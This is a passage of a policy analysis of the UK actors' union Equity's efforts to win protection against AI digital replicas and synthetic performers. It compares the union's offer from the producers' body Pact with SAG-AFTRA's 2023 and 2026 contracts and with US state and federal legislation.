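Equity asked for image rights two years before the music group did, so it has a better claim to influence on this issue than on copyright. It no longer campaigns alone. OECD's *UK Celebrities Launch Campaign Against AI Voice Cloning Amid Rising Scams* (2026) reports that Hugh Bonneville, Nicola Coughlan and Matt Lucas launched a campaign in August 2026 for people to own their voices, which drew attention to AI scams. The law firm Mills & Reeve is calling for standalone legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Deepfake campaign demands stronger identity rights* (2026). Noizii's *UK Petition Launched for Personality Rights Protection* (2026) reports that Hayleigh Bosher, an intellectual property scholar at Brunel University of London, launched a petition in early December.

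On 30 November, the day voting on the Pact offer closed, Equity publicised an open letter to Nandy. Fleming and Equity's president, Lynda Rooke, headed the signatories, who included Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet, Brian Cox, Cate Blanchett, Olivia Colman, Emma Thompson, Kenneth Branagh, Judi Dench and Fry. They asked for rights over "voice, mannerisms, movements and likeness" that performers, politicians and the public could use against malicious replicas.

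Equity said more than 5,000 of its members had signed the petition, which would be about a tenth of the union. *Cate Blanchett, Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and More Urge UK Government* (Bryant, 2026) put the total above 6,000. The Guardian's figure of more than two dozen probably counts only the well-known names. The petition page, Megaphone UK's *Protect Performers*, describes the signatories as "members and supporters", so some may not belong to Equity. The page passed 1,000 signatures on 23 November and 5,000 less than two days later, which looks more like an organised push than a gradual public response.

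The letter's famous signatories won it wide coverage, including in The Guardian, Variety and Deadline. Euronews' *Judi Dench and Cate Blanchett among actors urging UK government* (2026) appeared in a dozen languages. The letter appealed to people well beyond the acting profession by citing sexual abuse and threats to democracy alongside performers' livelihoods. Equity (2026) had used a similar argument in September, when Nandy promised to tackle abusive images and the union responded by asking for personality rights. Linking these issues is sensible politics, but the letter's claim that "there are no protections in place" is overstated, because criminal offences and partial civil remedies exist.

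Nandy's department promised to consider how to protect people's image rights without getting in the way of "legitimate innovation", though Inquisitr could not establish whether Nandy or the government had replied to the letter itself. The department also said a consultation on digital replicas would open before the end of the year. This was a limited concession, because the government had already promised in March to explore a new digital replica or personality right and had planned the consultation for the summer. In October, Dinenage asked when it would start and which minister was responsible for AI and copyright after departments were reorganised. There was no sign in early December that the consultation had opened.

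## How the results compare with SAG-AFTRA's

SAG-AFTRA, the main American union for screen actors, had collective terms on digital replicas three years before Pact made Equity its offer. It is also much larger than Equity. The World Economic Forum's *This union leader cut the deal to protect entertainers from AI* puts its membership at more than 160,000, though that includes journalists and television hosts. SAG-AFTRA negotiates its main film and television contracts with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the Hollywood studios and streamers.

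### The 2023 strike

SAG-AFTRA's film and television actors struck for almost four months in 2023, partly over AI. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* attributes the breakdown over AI to the studios' long resistance to contract rules for technology that producers do not yet regularly use. Pact later gave Equity a similar reason for refusing forward-looking protection.

The new contract took effect on 9 November 2023, the day the strike ended. Members ratified it on 5 December with 78.33% of the vote, according to DLA Piper's *Inside the SAG-AFTRA collective bargaining agreement* (2023). TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Releases Summary of Agreement, Including Details on AI Protections* explains that a producer who used a performer's replica now had to pay for the days the performer would otherwise have worked in person. The producer might still save on studio time and travel, but had much less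 reason to use a replica just to save on wages.

Pay was less secure when the producer had not made the replica, for example when the performer already owned one. The producer needed consent and had to contribute to the union's benefit funds, but the fee was negotiable. Producers could also use a replica to dub a performance into another language without asking the performer.

Producers had to give notice of a scan and make the consent wording conspicuous, but they could refuse to hire anyone who declined. SAG-AFTRA's *Instagram Live Q & A on AI* conceded this but argued that producers had always been able to insist on scans and had just been less open about it. Advance notice is useful, but an actor who needs the job may not feel free to refuse.

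The contract did not require consent for AI training. SAG-AFTRA told members it could revisit the subject if the courts and the US Copyright Office found that training required consent. The terms on synthetic performers were also contentious, because producers only had to notify the union and bargain before using one. Justine Bateman, an actor and film-maker who had advised the union on AI, publicly criticised the contract for allowing them at all. More than a fifth of voters rejected the deal, though some may have objected to terms unrelated to AI.

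### The video game strike

Video game performers waited longer for AI terms. They struck from July 2024 to June 2025, mainly over AI, and ratified a new agreement in July 2025. The agreement requires consent and disclosure for digital replicas, and performers can suspend their consent to new replica material during a strike. Technology Law's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement* presents the AI terms as the notable change, though the agreement also raised wages and added safety protocols.

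Some voice actors were unhappy with their own union before that strike began. In January 2024, SAG-AFTRA signed an agreement with Replica Studios, an AI voice company, on licensing replicas for games. The union said affected performers had approved it, but several prominent voice actors said they knew nothing about it.

### The 2026 film and television contract

SAG-AFTRA renewed its film and television contract without a strike. Talks began in February 2026 and ran for five weeks, then paused while the studios negotiated with the writers' union. They resumed on 27 April and led to a deal on 2 May, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*. Voting ended on 4 June, with 91.42% of returned ballots in favour, as SAG-AFTRA's *Summer 2026* (2026) reports. The contract runs for four years from July 2026, a year longer than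 usual, as the studios had asked.

Many of the AI clauses close gaps in the 2023 contract. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) explains that producers can now build a replica from footage they shot for the film, without scanning the actor. The new contract gives such a replica the same protections as one made from a scan. Otherwise a producer could have argued that an actor who had never been scanned had no replica rights.

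Another clause lets producers alter a finished performance without fresh consent if they stay within what was "scripted, performed and/or recorded". The new contract limits "scripted" to a script the performer received by the last day they performed the scene, so dialogue rewritten months later does not count.

When a producer uses a replica it did not make, the performer now gets at least the union's day rate, plus residuals (payments for reuse) where a live performance would have earned them. Dubbing with a replica will require consent, but only for productions that start principal photography on or after 1 July 2027.

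Producers must limit access to replica files to people with a legitimate business need and make commercially reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised copying. They also stay responsible for a replica they transfer to another company, unless the union approves the new owner's finances and the new owner accepts the same duties in writing. The transfer rule matters because companies in the industry often sell films and libraries.

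The scanning clause is weaker. A producer must have an "articulable business reason" for asking to scan someone, but does not automatically have to disclose that reason. The strike clause bans using a replica where the producer needs consent and the performer could refuse to work.

SAG-AFTRA had wanted a levy on synthetic performers, which people in the industry nicknamed the "Tilly Tax" after Tilly Norwood. A producer would have paid a union fund the amount a human actor would have earned in the role. Two studio sources told TheWrap that this was a nonstarter because the studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical.

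SAG-AFTRA settled for a commitment that producers do not intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value". A producer that wants to use one must notify the union, bargain with it and show that the synthetic performer adds value even compared with a digital replica of a real actor. The union can take a dispute to arbitration and seek damages above the wage a human would have earned. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's national executive director, expects the process to take about a month and hopes the delay and uncertainty will put producers off. The contract does not define "significant additional value", so its effect will depend heavily on how arbitrators interpret the phrase.

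SAG-AFTRA won the right to be told when a producer sells an outside company a licence to train a public, commercial AI model on performances. On request, the producer must also discuss the licence and any payment to performers with the union, but performers cannot refuse. The clause does not apply to studios that train their own models or share recordings with affiliated companies. The writers' union got a similar notice-and-discussion clause, according to Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*. This suggests that the studios had settled on how much they would concede.

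The 91.42% approval vote makes the contract look more popular than the evidence shows. *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026) reports that only about 19% of eligible members voted, so fewer than one in five actively backed it. Welk, in *SAG-AFTRA's AI Deal Closes Key Loopholes in Hollywood Actor Protections*, noted that some actors would be dissatisfied without an outright ban on AI and synthetic performers. A ban was probably out of reach, but their worry about jobs is reasonable, since the contract lets producers use replicas and synthetic performers.

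### Equity's pledge

After the American vote, Equity pledged to accept nothing below the "global industry standard" on AI. The table compares the published terms. The American column includes rules from 2023 that the new contract left in place.

| Term | SAG-AFTRA, 2026 contract | Equity, Pact offer |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Required, except for changes within the original script, performance or recording | Required for each project; exceptions not published |
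| Pay | Pay for the days a replica saves; day rate as a minimum if the producer did not make the replica | Required; rate not published |
| Replicas made without a scan | Same protections as scanned replicas | Not published |
| Dubbing | Consent required for productions that start filming from July 2027 | Not published |
| Security | Limited access, reasonable protection, continuing duties after a transfer | Limited access; other duties not published |
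| Deletion | No clause among the 2026 AI terms | Equity reportedly failed to secure it |
| Strikes | No use where the producer needs consent and the performer could refuse work | No use where the producer needs consent |
| Synthetic performers | Notice, bargaining and arbitration | General safeguards for human creativity; details not published |
| AI training | Notice and discussion of some licences; no consent | No explicit protection |

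The Pact offer appears to borrow directly from SAG-AFTRA's contract. The strike clause quoted by Cedar News has almost the same wording as SAG-AFTRA's, and the limits on file access match.

Fleming listed what he meant by the global standard in The Canary's *Equity congratulates SAG-AFTRA and says AI standards must become UK benchmark* (2026): scanning, consent, data security, remuneration and a commitment to favour human performances. On the published terms, Equity has matched the American contract on consent for each project and access to files. It has also secured payment, but nobody outside the talks can compare the rates. It is not known whether Equity matched the American rules on scanning.

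The commitment to human performers is more doubtful. American producers have to bargain over a synthetic performer and may face damages. If the Pact offer contains only a general principle, it would fall well short of the American terms, and Equity would have broken its pledge on one of the five points Fleming named.

His list did not include AI training, so Equity could meet the pledge without winning the consent it had demanded. The offer still seems to fall slightly below the American contract on training, because SAG-AFTRA at least gets notice of some licences.

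Equity probably met most of the pledge, but no public information clearly shows that the Pact offer is stronger on AI than the American contract. The full text of the offer is not public and could change that judgement. Its absence is not suspicious in itself, because SAG-AFTRA's video game agreement also took months to appear in full after ratification.

### Legislation

SAG-AFTRA has done better than Equity in legislation, but mostly at state level. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which the union backed, protects a person's voice as well as their name and likeness. California passed two more laws that year with the union's support. One requires consent from a dead performer's estate for certain replicas. The other voids a contract term that lets a replica do work the performer would have done in person, but only if the contract lacks a reasonably specific description of the uses and the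 performer had neither a lawyer nor a union negotiating for them.

A British version of that contract rule would help audio artists. It would also be easier to pass than a full personality right, because it would affect contracts between performers and producers but not satire or journalism.

California has since passed a SAG-AFTRA-backed law requiring adverts shown there to disclose when they use synthetic performers (Law360, *Calif. AI Law Requires Ads To Disclose 'Synthetic Performers'*). Disclosure may embarrass advertisers, but it does not compensate actors who lose work to synthetic performers.

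The United States still has no federal right over digital replicas. The NO FAKES bill would create one covering voice and visual likeness, but not the mannerisms and movement that Equity's proposal includes. Online platforms would have to remove unlicensed replicas, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026).

The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously advanced the NO FAKES Act on 18 June 2026 (McDermott, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*). Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel* reported that a few senators had raised free speech concerns but thought they could resolve them before a full Senate vote. Congress had still not passed the bill on 21 November, when Bryan Lourd, chief executive of the talent agency CAA, urged it to do so (Galindo, 2026, *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to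 Pass NO FAKES Act*).

The American campaign is still further along than Equity's, since it has a bill and a committee vote while Equity has only been promised a consultation. SAG-AFTRA can also lobby more legislatures, whereas Equity depends on Westminster because the devolved parliaments have no general power over intellectual property. In March, Crabtree-Ireland called collective bargaining "the fastest and most effective way" to regulate AI, as Fortune (2026) reported. As a union leader, he has an interest in saying so, but bargaining has also produced more for Equity than its campaign for a personality right.

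### Why Equity's terms came later

The American terms took effect in November 2023, and the Pact terms would start in January 2027, almost 38 months later.

Contract cycles explain some of the gap between the two unions' deals. SAG-AFTRA's contract came up for renewal in mid-2023, when actors were already worried about generative AI, while Equity's talks with Pact began only in 2024. If Equity and Pact had finished that September, as they had hoped, the gap could have been about 11 months. The other 27 months or so arose mainly because the talks overran.

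Strike law is probably the biggest reason Equity's talks with Pact overran. SAG-AFTRA could stop its members' work for months, while Equity could not easily call a strike. UK law also bans sympathy strikes, so Equity could not strike in support of SAG-AFTRA in 2023. The studios settled with SAG-AFTRA without a strike in 2026, but they knew what another one could cost them, whereas Pact had less reason to hurry.

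This explanation has limits, because an employer that can survive a long strike can still hold out. SAG-AFTRA had the same right to strike in the video game dispute, yet its members were on strike for almost 11 months and got their terms about 20 months after the film and television actors.

SAG-AFTRA's size also gives it more bargaining power, since a full strike can shut down much of Hollywood. It is hard to blame Equity's delay on a lack of interest among actors, because turnout in its December 2025 ballot was about four times that in SAG-AFTRA's 2026 ratification vote, although the two votes were on different questions.

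The studios' American base helps explain the last few months of Equity's talks with Pact. British producers who work for American streamers had good reason to wait for the Los Angeles talks, and the shared wording suggests that the wait mattered. The Welsh agreement fits this account, since producers working for S4C reached terms with Equity before Pact did. But the 2023 American contract was available from the start of Equity's talks, so the studios' location does not explain why Pact and Equity failed to agree on similar terms in 2024.

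Equity's December 2025 ballot seems to have changed Pact's position, so holding it earlier might have saved a lot of time. Equity also wanted AI training to require performers' consent, which SAG-AFTRA had not won. If Pact's offer before the ballot matched terms in other countries, as Pact said, Equity could probably have had something like the 2023 American terms sooner but chose to hold out for more.

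Equity gained something by holding out. A deal that copied the American contract in 2024 might have lacked the strike clause and the limits on file access, which SAG-AFTRA won only in 2026. But Equity did not get the consent for AI training it had held out for.
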